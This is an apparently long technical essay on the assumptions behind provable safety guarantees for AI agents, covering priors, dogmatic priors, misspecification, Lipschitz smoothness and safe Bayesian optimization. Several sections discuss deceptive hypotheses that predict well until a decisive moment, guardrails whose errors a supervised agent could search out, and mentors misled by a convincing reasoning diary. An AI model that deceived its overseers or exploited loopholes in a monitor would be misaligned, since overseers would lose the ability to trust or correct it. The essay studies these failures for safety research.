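Other agents make the problem harder. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each have a list of strategies the other might use. Suppose each list consists of every strategy that needs at most one second of computing per move. Keeping track of all these strategies takes Alice much longer than a second, so her own strategy isn't on Bob's list. If Bob learns the same way, his strategy isn't on Alice's list either.

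The *grain of truth problem* is to find a natural class of strategies that contains a good learner for that same class. Kosoy and Pathak describe it as still open, despite some progress. Listing all computable worlds doesn't solve it, because an agent that weighs all of them exactly is not itself computable, so a world with two such agents is on neither agent's list.

The conservative imitator has an easier task because it only has to model its mentor, and it can run on a computer powerful enough to hold such a model. But Cohen and colleagues call realizability a main weakness of their results, because any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They think it's plausible that if the closest model on the list rarely causes a given disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this.

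### Very small priors

Suppose the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. A common choice of prior gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe gets about 10⁻³⁰¹. If an event E takes another 100 bits to describe, the imaginary world where E is disastrous gets about 10⁻³³¹. To limit the risk of causing E to 1%, Cohen and Hutter's agent needs a 1 − β of about 10⁻³³³, which is too small to represent in ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

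If an imitator's mentor takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities exceeds 10¹²¹¹. For a person, 1,000 bits (125 bytes) is a very short description. When Christiano discussed the imitator with Cohen, he considered models a trillion bits long.

Both papers respond to this concern by starting with a mentor-led period and treating the posterior at its end as the new prior. If half the remaining weight is on models that confidently get the next action wrong, a single observation nearly doubles the weight on the truth. About 1,000 such observations would raise that weight from 10⁻³⁰¹ to a substantial fraction.

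Cohen and colleagues also describe a case where this barely helps. Many models have similar weights and almost agree with the truth, but one of them is wrong at the first step, another at the second, and so on. If there are a million equally likely models, watching the mentor for 1,000 steps rules out only 1,000 of them, and the weight on the truth rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 999,000.

The reply is also limited for the pessimistic agent, because the mentored period can make up for a long description of the world but not for a long description of the event. Until E happens, the imaginary world's weight stays at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the real world's. Even if the real world's posterior rose close to 1, a 1% risk would still require a 1 − β of about 10⁻³². That is much better than 10⁻³³³, but the agent would still have to take extremely improbable worlds seriously.

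### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Cohen and colleagues note that there are no clear criteria for choosing that language, so program length doesn't determine what the prior should be.

For pure prediction, the choice of programming language matters little, because a bad choice only causes some extra errors before the predictor learns from the data. A translator of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another. Changing the language therefore changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, at least for sequences that a program can generate without randomness.

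An agent that chooses actions has no such protection. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, maximizes expected reward over all computable worlds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, there is a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow that policy almost regardless of the alternatives.

Suppose the policy is to leave a chemical plant switched off, which has an expected reward of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 under an ordinary prior over all computable worlds. The proof adds a dogmatic world, which behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the plant is off but gives zero reward forever once the agent switches it on. If the dogmatic world gets 100 times the weight of the ordinary prior, switching on the plant has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. This is less than 0.05, so the agent leaves the plant off.

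While the plant is off, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights. The agent will consider switching the plant on only if it comes to expect almost nothing from leaving it off (less than about 0.01 in this example). This is true even though the prior gives positive weight to every computable world, including the real one, so prior mass on the truth is not enough to make an agent perform well.

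Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. It is based on a programming language in which every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions before they reach the simulated world. The agent's expectations, averaged over all possible scramblings, don't depend on its actions, so every policy counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural because even its shortest program has more than m bits. But nobody has a definition of "natural" that would exclude all such languages.

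The dogmatic world has the same structure as the imaginary world that keeps Cohen and Hutter's agent from causing E. In both, everything is normal until the agent does something new, and then the reward is zero forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes the resemblance closer by giving each environment its own such counterpart. A pessimistic agent needs some of these worlds to be safe, but too many will paralyse it.

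The pessimistic agent is also easier to paralyse than AIXI. A dogmatic world has to outweigh the alternatives to control an agent that maximizes expected value, but it can rule out an action for the pessimistic agent with any posterior above 1 − β. If 1 − β is 10⁻¹¹, a posterior just over one in a hundred billion is enough.

The usual remedy for a dogmatic prior is more exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example. An agent should avoid exploring where there may be traps, but a mentor can explore on its behalf. If the mentor switches on the plant and a positive reward follows, that refutes the dogmatic world. Cohen and Hutter's result that the agent eventually matches its mentor holds for any prior with positive weight on the true world and mentor, so a dogmatic prior can delay the agent but can't keep it below the mentor's level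 forever. The result gives no rates, so the delay could be longer than any useful lifetime.

The designers also have to estimate the prior probability of the truth. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting the imitator's threshold α a few orders of magnitude below w, the prior of the mentor's true policy, but they can't offer general guidance on estimating w. Suppose the designers think w is 10⁻⁶ and choose α = 10⁻⁸ to keep the risk below 1%. If w is really 10⁻⁹, α/w is 10 and the theorem guarantees nothing. If they choose a much smaller α to be safe, the imitator may ask for help far more often.

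Kosoy argues that requiring safety makes choosing a prior only slightly harder. An AI powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of the world and the people in it, so modelling the mentor isn't much of an extra demand. Kosoy also thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone writes the prior down, since a learning algorithm can have one implicitly.

This is a good reason to expect that a capable agent's prior is not absurd, but it doesn't help with α. A system can predict well without anyone knowing whether its prior gave the truth a probability of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, and the safety bound depends on which it is.

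### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

A wide list of hypotheses also contains deceptive ones, which predict well until a decisive moment. The conservative imitator guards against this kind of hypothesis. Some of these hypotheses may describe intelligent beings who choose their predictions to manipulate the agent. Collecting more ordinary data won't remove them, because they predict ordinary data correctly.

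Kosoy argues that delegation exposes deceptive hypotheses. At the decisive moment, a deceptive hypothesis and the true one disagree about what the mentor might do, so the agent delegates, and the mentor's response counts against the deceptive hypothesis. As long as the agent hasn't dropped the true hypothesis, each deception takes up some of the mentor's time instead of causing a catastrophe.

The difficulty is the number of deceptive models. For a deterministic mentor, Kosoy's sketch of a query bound depends on m/w, the prior weight of all deceptive models divided by that of the truth. Christiano guesses that this ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. For that, a deceptive model need only be 100 bits shorter than the truth, which is one part in ten billion of a trillion-bit description. There would then be about 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive models no longer than the truth, because one can pad the short model with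 arbitrary bits. A mentor who answered a billion queries per second would need about 40 trillion years to deal with them one at a time.

Cohen expected an honest model to be shorter than a deceptive one. A deceptive model has to work out the correct prediction and then decide when to depart from it, so removing the second step should leave a shorter, honest model. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. If the honest model is a detailed simulation of a person, some shorter program may be able to reconstruct that simulation and also misuse it.

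They also disagreed about whether deceptive models would use up the mentor's time one by one. Cohen pointed out that one query can remove many models at once if they all err at the same important moment, and that no deceptive model gains anything by choosing a less important moment just to use up the mentor's time. Christiano replied that if there are two billion competent deceptive models and the agent will make only a billion queries, some good opportunities must go unguarded, and a competent model would use one of them. Cohen objected that the agent queries the mentor whenever its top models disagree, rather than deciding in advance which moments to guard, so the attempt itself would trigger a query.

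A complete hypothesis has to describe a universe and specify where in it the agent's observations come from. Kosoy accepted Christiano's point that a hypothesis in which someone simulates the agent to manipulate it can shorten the second part, because it explains why the agent is at just the point where manipulating it would be worthwhile. Kosoy then proposed a prior that allows a large fixed length for the second part, so that shortening it brings no advantage. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, but Kosoy thought most flaws would affect the honest and deceptive hypotheses about equally.

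Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the ratio. Christiano expected the number of queries to grow with the square of m/w when the mentor sometimes acts at random, so even a moderate ratio of 1,000 would mean about a million queries. The agent might also have to run about 1,000 models at each step, where an efficient learner would run one. If many AI systems used the same method, they might all stop to ask for help at the same time, which could be dangerous in itself.

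### When the truth is not on the list

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when no hypothesis on the list is true. Jewson (2026) reviews this case in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the real process. More data normally reduces the influence of a poor prior, but generally doesn't fix a set of models that leaves out the truth.

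The model closest to the truth overall can be badly wrong where it matters. Suppose a valve fails with probability 0.1% on ordinary days and 50% on frosty days, and one day in a hundred is frosty. The agent's models all assume a constant failure rate, and the closest one has the average rate, about 0.6%. After 10,000 days the agent's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points, and more data will make it smaller. On a frosty day, the agent is confident that the risk is 0.6% when it is 50%.

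Pessimism hardly helps here. After those 10,000 days, even a constant-rate model that fits the data a hundred billion times worse than the best one predicts a failure rate of only about 1.3%. Planning for the worst case over a set of models protects the agent only if some model in the set predicts the danger.

The martingale bound fails too, because the cancellation in its proof works only for the true model. Suppose the best model on the list is right about everything except that it rules out an observation that occurs once in a million steps. When the observation occurs, that model's posterior drops to zero.

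Bayesian learning can even fail to settle on the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The models are polynomials of various degrees that all assume the same amount of noise everywhere, which is false because about half the points have no noise.

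The flat line y = 0 is the best model on the list. It predicts y best, has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and starts with substantial prior weight. Yet as the sample grows, the posterior moves to more and more complex models, which predict badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the Bayesian learner without the points at exactly zero, it did very well, even though those points lie on the correct line. In a related setup with a single large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would have needed.

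Grünwald and van Ommen repair this by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, which makes the posterior respond less strongly to data. Their algorithm, *SafeBayes*, chooses η by testing predictions on the data as they arrive, and picks about 0.4 in the polynomial example. They caution that it is unclear how often such failures occur with real data.

Raising likelihoods to a fixed power η below 1 would not weaken the martingale bound when the truth is on the list. For any rival model, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the truth, raised to such a power, still never rises in expectation. Learning would be slower, however. With η = 0.4, a false model that ordinary updating pushes below a threshold of 10⁻¹¹ in 37 observations would take 92. Nor would the change create a bound when the truth is missing from the list, as in the valve example, where no value of η produces a model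 that accounts for frost.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

One response is to stop requiring each hypothesis to describe everything. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy helped to develop, uses hypotheses that make some claims about the world and leave the rest open. For the valve, such a hypothesis could be that the daily risk of failure is between 0.1% and 50%, which is true even though it doesn't mention frost.

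A simple version replaces one probability distribution with a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of distributions, and judges each choice by its worst case in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with bets. Suppose the probability of drawing a red ball is between 30% and 60%. A bet that pays 100 if the ball is red is worth 30, and one that pays 100 if it isn't red is worth 40. An ordinary Bayesian would value the two at 100 in total.

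Hypotheses can leave a great deal unspecified. In one class of problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), each hypothesis recommends a single action in each situation and constrains only that action's outcome.

Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a learning problem. An adversary picks one hypothesis from a known list. In each round the learner chooses an action, and the adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the hypothesis allows. Regret compares the learner's reward with the most that someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee. Because the learner doesn't have to predict the adversary's choices, the adversary can be an agent more powerful than the learner. An ordinary list of worlds could not include such an agent.

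They give the first efficient algorithm for a case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, which is about 1,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. Several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithms.

This is progress on realizability, but it doesn't yet bound catastrophe. The regret is sublinear, not subconstant, and the problem has no traps, since every round offers the same choices. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that explores in this way could still be trapped after one step. The implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

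Partial hypotheses still require some realizability, because at least one of them has to be true. Designers can meet this requirement more easily with weaker hypotheses, but those guarantee less. For example, a hypothesis that allows any risk from 0% to 100% is certainly true, but it is useless for deciding whether to open the valve.

*Agnostic* learning drops the assumption and requires only that the learner do about as well as the best policy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning this usually takes an infeasible amount of data. Even with enough data, this guarantee does not make the learner safe if every policy in the class is dangerous.

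### Approximating the posterior

A designer who accepts the prior still has to compute the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate it. This is called *amortized inference* because the slow work is done once, in training, and each later estimate is fast. They cite results on causal structures and language models as signs that this is feasible. They also hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the ones people use when they think cautiously about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything.

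The theorem is still usable if the network's errors have a known limit, but the guardrail has to be more cautious. Suppose the network's estimate of the true theory's posterior is never less than a tenth of the exact value, and its estimates for all theories add up to at most 1. If the designers make α ten times smaller, the true theory stays in the top set with the same probability as before. If the network may understate the harm a theory predicts by up to half a percentage point, the designers can lower the guardrail's threshold by the same amount.

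Training doesn't normally provide such a limit. As in Suwandi's analysis of trained predictors, the error can be small on average but large where it matters, and here the network could give the true theory no weight at all. Sampling has a similar weakness. The pessimistic agent's safety can depend on a theory with a posterior of 10⁻¹¹, and a program that draws theories from the exact posterior needs about a hundred billion draws, on average, to find it.

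In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggests ways to search for missing theories more directly. Designers could train many networks from different starting points or, for each prediction, train a second network to make the opposite one. If the second network fits the data almost as easily, the agent should treat the question as open. These methods might reveal important disagreements, but Kosoy does not prove that they would find the true theory.

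The errors also matter more when another agent chooses the actions. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in a million. That error rate would be good for randomly chosen actions, but an agent that searches through ten million dangerous actions for one that passes will find about ten. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to correct for the errors of a learned risk estimator when the agent it supervises may have learned to find loopholes in it.

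## How hard is it to justify smoothness of risk?

A smoothness bound requires an action that works in one situation to be nearly as good in similar ones, but it doesn't require the true world to be on a list. How plausible the smoothness requirement is depends on which situations count as similar and on how large L is.

### The case for smoothness

Plaut and colleagues argue that borrowing from similar experiences is fundamental to learning, and cite research in psychology and education. A doctor who has seen a treatment work for a 60-year-old expects it to work for a similar patient of 61. An agent that couldn't make this kind of inference would have to ask for help in every new situation.

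Their result also seems to require very little. The algorithm needs neither the value of L nor the details of the representation, as long as *some* representation satisfies local generalization. The payoffs can change between steps, as long as they always satisfy the condition.

Smoothness is also more plausible because the payoffs are probabilities, which can change gradually even where outcomes change abruptly. Suppose a robot aims to stop near the edge of a platform, and its stopping position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Moving the target 1 cm closer to the edge raises the chance of a fall by at most about 4 percentage points.

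### Some L always exists

A real agent meets only finitely many different situations, and on a finite set of points every risk function satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some L. If risks lie between 0 and 1 and no two points are closer than s, then L = 1/s works, because no two risks differ by more than 1. For a gauge that reports wind speed to the nearest 0.1 km/h, L = 10 per km/h holds for every possible pattern of risk, even one where safe and fatal readings alternate.

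For such an agent, the claim that risk is smooth is informative only if we also state how large L is. Suppose an action is perfectly safe in one situation and certainly fatal in another situation 0.001 away, where the mentor would safely do something else. Then L must be at least 1,000.

The regret bound is proportional to L. With one feature and a million steps, the power of T in the 2024 bound is 0.01. Multiplying it by L = 1,000 gives 10, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 1. The agent would have to run for 10¹⁵ steps to bring the product down to 0.01 with one feature, or 10¹⁰⁵ steps with ten.

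The bucket-splitting algorithm has explicit constants, but they don't help here. If the mentor switches actions once, a regret of at most 1% over a million steps requires about 632,000 initial buckets. The limit on queries is then about 3.2 million, more than the number of steps.

Changing the units doesn't help either. If the designers multiply every feature by 1,000, L falls from 1,000 to 1, but the space becomes 1,000 times as wide. The part of the query bound that depends on width then grows by a factor of 1,000 if there is one feature, and by a factor of a billion if there are three.

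The requirement that some suitable representation exists is also too easy to satisfy. A representation could map every situation where a drone pilot would land to one point, and every situation where the pilot would divert to another point one unit away. Local generalization would then hold with L = 1, because it restricts only pairs of situations where the mentor, here the pilot, acts differently. But anyone who could compute this representation would already know what the pilot would do in every situation.

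### Cliff edges

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a physical example in which a system's distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the distance shrinks toward zero, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit.

If it starts 1 cm from the target, the distances under the two settings are 0.99 and 1.01 cm after 100 steps. After 100,000 steps, one is less than a thousandth of a millimetre and the other is about 220 metres. If leaving a one-metre zone is fatal, changing a by 0.0002 raises the risk over 100,000 steps from 0 to 1, so L is at least 5,000. Over the first 100 steps, neither setting carries any risk. The size of L can therefore depend on how far ahead the designers look.

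Risk can change even more abruptly in software. On a Unix computer, the command `rm -r logs/*` deletes the contents of the `logs` folder. With one extra space, `rm -r logs/ *` deletes that folder and nearly everything else in the current directory. Random error doesn't smooth out this jump as it does for the robot, because the computer executes exactly what the agent types.

For text, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the largest shift in a model's output after the smallest possible edit, such as adding one character. If designers measured risk this way, L would never be more than 1, since every edit counts as a distance of at least 1. A limit of 1 is useless, though, because any two different commands are at least 1 apart, so the bound allows any risk at all for a command the agent hasn't seen before. The strength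 of the bound depends on L multiplied by the distances between the situations the agent has to compare.

A better representation of a command might be the list of files it would delete, which puts these two commands far apart. But a command that deletes 40 old logs and one that also deletes the only copy of a company's accounts would still differ by only one entry. The designers could give important files more weight, but then they would have to know which files are important. Each such repair puts more knowledge about danger into the representation before the agent starts to learn.

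### Measuring the right distance

Plaut and colleagues' agent can use an *out-of-distribution detector*, which scores how unfamiliar an input is, instead of measuring distances itself. But the scores have to track distances in a representation where risk is smooth.

Suppose the true distance can be up to c times the detector's score. If the agent acts alone whenever the score is at most r, a mistake can add a risk of up to c · L · r instead of L · r. With c = 100, a limit the designers meant to be 0.1% becomes 10%.

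If the detector ignores an important feature, no value of c is large enough. In the example of the valve that often fails on frosty days, a detector that uses only camera images might score a frosty morning as familiar, and the agent would then open the valve as the operator did the day before. Conversely, a detector that reacts strongly to changes in lighting would make the agent ask for help whenever a cloud passed. Designers who can't say what L is may still be able to test a detector on known hazards, but such tests don't cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

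### Why engineers can't supply a kernel norm

Most algorithms like SafeOpt need a bound on the kernel norm to set the width of their confidence band. Fiedler and colleagues looked for a way to get this bound from ordinary engineering knowledge and concluded that there isn't one at present.

Some formulas for the norm work for any kernel, but they need exact values of the unknown function, and in general designers can use them only to compute lower bounds. Others work for particular kernels and express the norm as a weighted sum or an integral over frequencies. These show that the norm penalizes rapid oscillation, but designers can't use them to turn realistic knowledge about a machine into a number. For example, the norm for the squared-exponential kernel depends on every derivative of the function. An engineer may know how quickly a drone's safety margin changes with a setting, but is unlikely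 to know anything about the margin's tenth derivative.

This is less of a problem elsewhere in machine learning, where proofs often need the norm only to be finite. SafeOpt needs a numerical bound on the norm to run, and needs it from the start, because the designers can't use trial and error to tune an algorithm whose errors destroy the machine.

In practice, programmers have usually replaced the proven band with a fixed one, such as two standard deviations on each side. To test this, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each function. The true function left the two-standard-deviation band at one or more points in about 27% of cases. This failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points.

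They then ran the optimization itself on 100 functions, 10,000 times each. The table's last column shows how far the function's value at the best setting found had risen from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum. The last row shows a variant that doesn't use the norm for safety.

| Version | Runs with a safety violation | Violations for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
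|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed band of two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Assumed norm of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Assumed norm of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Assumed norm of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only variant | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The designers set the allowed failure rate at 1%. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average failure rate was below this limit, but for one function more than 13% of the runs were unsafe. A tester who looked only at the average would have missed this. The guarantee should hold for each function separately, and it failed because the assumed norm was wrong.

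Designers can't rely on choosing a generous bound either. Setting the bound to twice the correct norm kept the algorithm safe but stopped it from starting in about two-thirds of runs. It's also hard to say which bounds are generous, because nobody has a good sense of what a typical norm is.

The kernel can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a length scale four times too long, which amounts to assuming that the function varies more slowly than it does, safety violations occurred even though they supplied the true function's norm.

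### Relying on the Lipschitz constant alone

The variant in the last row is *Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization*, or LoSBO. It assumes that the designers know a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a value y at one setting, it accepts any setting at distance d for which

y − E − L · d ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. Since the true value at the measured setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L · d over that distance, every accepted setting is safe.

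Suppose an engineer measures a drone's safety margin as 2, with an error of at most 0.3, L is 3, and the margin must stay at or above 0. LoSBO then accepts every setting up to about 0.57 away. If both assumptions are true, LoSBO's guarantee has no probability of failure, unlike SafeOpt's. The Gaussian process still helps choose which accepted setting to try next, so a bad kernel can waste measurements but can't make the algorithm unsafe.

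Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases. A large measurement error can also make a safe setting look unsafe and trigger an emergency stop. To avoid these false alarms, they suggest setting E to twice the actual limit on the error, which makes the algorithm more cautious.

The experiments don't show that users can find a valid L. Fiedler and colleagues set L by calculating the steepest slope of each test function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which a user who doesn't know the function can't do. With a valid L and a valid limit on the error, the proof already guarantees zero violations.

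Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Physics can sometimes supply a real bound. If a car always brakes at 8 m/s² or harder, its stopping distance at speeds up to 30 m/s grows by at most 3.75 metres for each extra metre per second. This holds even at speeds in that range that nobody has tested, but it depends on the car braking that hard, which it can't do on an icy road.

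### Why measurements can't confirm L

Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant L is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate as the kernel norm. It is hard to estimate because measurements can show only that a proposed L is too small.

Any two measured points give a slope, which is the difference in their values divided by the distance between them. If this slope is greater than L by more than measurement error can explain, L is too small. But even if every measured slope is below L, the function could still be steeper than L somewhere between the measured points.

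Suppose the engineer measures the drone's margin at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and it is exactly 2 each time. The data fit a constant margin, for which L could be 0. They also fit a margin that drops from 2 to −1 between 0.42 and 0.43 and then recovers, for which L must be at least 300. A measurement at 0.43 would distinguish the two, but it would crash the drone if the margin does drop there.

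This is why Fiedler and colleagues reject methods that estimate L from data when even one safety violation matters. The algorithm has to estimate L from safe measurements, but it needs L to know which measurements are safe. Designers can avoid this problem by crashing a drone in simulation, but the steepest slope they find is only a lower bound on the simulator's L, which may differ from the real drone's.

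In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent can't even refute a proposed L in this way, because it never observes its payoffs. It observes where the mentor changes actions, but not how much worse the other action would have been.

A function's Lipschitz constant can be hard to calculate even when the function is completely known. Engineers know every weight in a trained neural network, yet *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) can only bound the network's Lipschitz constant, with a lower bound from sampling inputs and a very loose upper bound from multiplying the constants of the layers.

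### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues nevertheless estimate the kernel norm from data and prove a safety guarantee. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far.
2. It calculates the norm of each, which is possible because it built the functions itself.
3. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest one left as its bound.
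4. It uses this bound in a confidence band like SafeOpt's.

A neural network also estimates the norm. The algorithm can use this estimate to raise its bound, but the proof doesn't rely on it.

In the experiments, the settings allow a 1% chance that the 1,000 random functions are an unlucky sample. If they aren't, the estimated bound is at least as large as the true norm with probability at least 90%. The confidence band also has a 1% failure rate, so the probability of staying safe throughout is then at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

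An 11% risk would be far too high for many machines, but the designers could lower it. Under the same theorem, using about 6,600 random functions can reduce the 10% part to 0.1%. The harder problem is justifying the theorem's main assumption, that the norms of the random functions and the true function are independent draws from the same distribution.

A drone's true safety margin isn't sampled from the distribution its designers use to generate random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption imposes a prior on the true function and that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. In their experiments, the random functions are sums of about 500 kernel terms with weights between −1 and 1, so none can have a norm above 500. The designers have to choose a distribution of functions instead of guessing one bound on the norm, and the guarantee depends on how good that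 choice is.

They argue that this is still an improvement because their distribution covers a wide range of functions and the estimate changes as data arrive. In one test with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting in time when it assumed 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting.

In another test, the algorithm underestimated the norm for only 2 of 200 functions. But Tokmak and colleagues had built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, so this mostly checks that the method works when its assumption is roughly true. A trial on a real machine, in which the algorithm tuned the controller of a balancing pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment, is more independent evidence, but one trial isn't enough to tell how often the assumption holds.

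The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the points it has measured. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be roughest in unsafe areas, as in their example of a runaway system, so a single norm for the whole space would make the algorithm too cautious. But the region around the last safe measurement can extend past a cliff edge, where the algorithm has no data.

### How abruptly neural networks change

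Smoothness is harder to defend when the action is to let a trained system decide, which is what Liaw and Plaut's agent does when it commits. If that system is a neural network that behaves quite differently on two similar inputs, the reward for committing can jump between them even when the outside world is perfectly smooth. Liaw and Plaut list this as a limitation and say that real rewards may be smooth only in pieces, or not at all.

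In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues tried to build smoothness into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They limited the weights throughout training so that they could calculate a guaranteed bound on L. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

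The network's behaviour may be far less steep than this bound allows. In a batch of 393,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the largest value inside the constrained network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case. But a safety proof can use only the bound, and 10²⁶⁴ is too large to rule anything out.

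Measurements show that a language model's internal state can jump when its input changes very slightly. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, shifted the numerical representation of a prompt in extremely small steps and recorded the final internal state of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most steps left the final state unchanged, so the median slope was zero. A few caused jumps so steep that the average slope was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

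These slopes are large mainly because the steps were so small. The internal state never moved by more than about 0.015 in total. The jumps come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, so the underlying mathematical function may not be steep. But the jumps show that L can be enormous for the program that runs, even when the total change is tiny.

A tiny change in the input can still change the model's output when two words are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues chose such a point and tested a grid of inputs around it, in a square 0.00000002 wide. About 16% of neighbouring grid points led to different words, and the square contained roughly 800 separate regions. When one word has a clear lead, changes this small shouldn't affect the output.

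An agent that reasons at length makes many such choices, and each word influences the ones that follow. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) found that small changes to a prompt's representation made a model's reasoning diverge in sudden jumps, although the differences stayed within limits. It traces the amplification of these changes to the parts of the network that combine and transform information, while other parts dampen it.

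None of these experiments measured risk. Two lines of reasoning can use different words and still lead to equally safe actions, which leaves local generalization unaffected. But if one ends in `rm -r logs/*` and the other in `rm -r logs/ *`, L cannot be small for that prompt.

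## Which assumption fits which kind of agent?

Almost all of these results need a safe source of help in addition to a prior or a smoothness condition. The requirements on that help vary between designs.

| Agent | Source of help | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative agent | Mentor | Never gives up long-run value, and takes an optimal action with probability above ε in every state |
| Pessimistic agent, conservative imitator | Mentor | Follows a policy on the agent's countable list, and avoids the disasters in question |
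| Local generalization | Mentor | Follows one fixed policy from a known, learnable class, and need not be optimal |
| Abstaining agent | Option to do nothing | Always safe, with a reward of exactly 0 |
| SafeOpt | Safe seed | At least one setting that the designers already know to be safe |

The delegative agent can approach the best possible policy, but its mentor must meet the strictest requirement. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes irreversible mistakes, but their agent is then only about as safe as the mentor.

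Liaw and Plaut do without a mentor partly because giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. But doing nothing must then be safe at every step. This is true of a drone on the ground but not of one in flight, which can't simply switch off its motors.

### A mentor who doesn't understand the plan

A mentor also has to make sensible choices in situations the agent has created. One reader of Kosoy's work objected that a capable agent might be partway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to someone who doesn't know how reactors work. To avoid a catastrophe, that person would need to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its model of the world.

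Kosoy agreed that this is a problem. Even if the agent behaved exactly as the mentor would, its reasons would stay hidden, so the mentor couldn't take over and continue the same plan. Kosoy's solution is for the mentor to keep a diary of the reasoning behind each step. An agent that learns from this mentor would keep the diary too. The mentor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so the agent wouldn't either.

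The reader replied that this is essentially the same as making the agent transparent. Kosoy agreed but argued that designers wouldn't need a separate technique for transparency, because it would follow from how the agent learns.

Kosoy offered the diary as an idea that still needs formal analysis. Even with the diary, the mentor's job is hard. If a convincing but mistaken entry could persuade the mentor to start an unsafe reactor, the mentor isn't sane in Kosoy's sense and the theorem doesn't apply.

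### When the assumption is wrong

Even when an assumption is true, designers can misjudge the number in it. If the prior on the mentor's true policy is a tenth of what they thought, the conservative imitator's failure bound rises tenfold, for example from 1% to 10%. The bound for local generalization also rises tenfold if L is ten times larger than they thought.

The two errors can take different amounts of data to correct. Making the imitator's threshold α ten times smaller multiplies its query bound by 1,000, although the actual number of queries may rise much less. Making the distance limit r ten times smaller can require 10ⁿ times as many examples to cover a space with n features, which is ten times as many for one feature and a million times as many for six.

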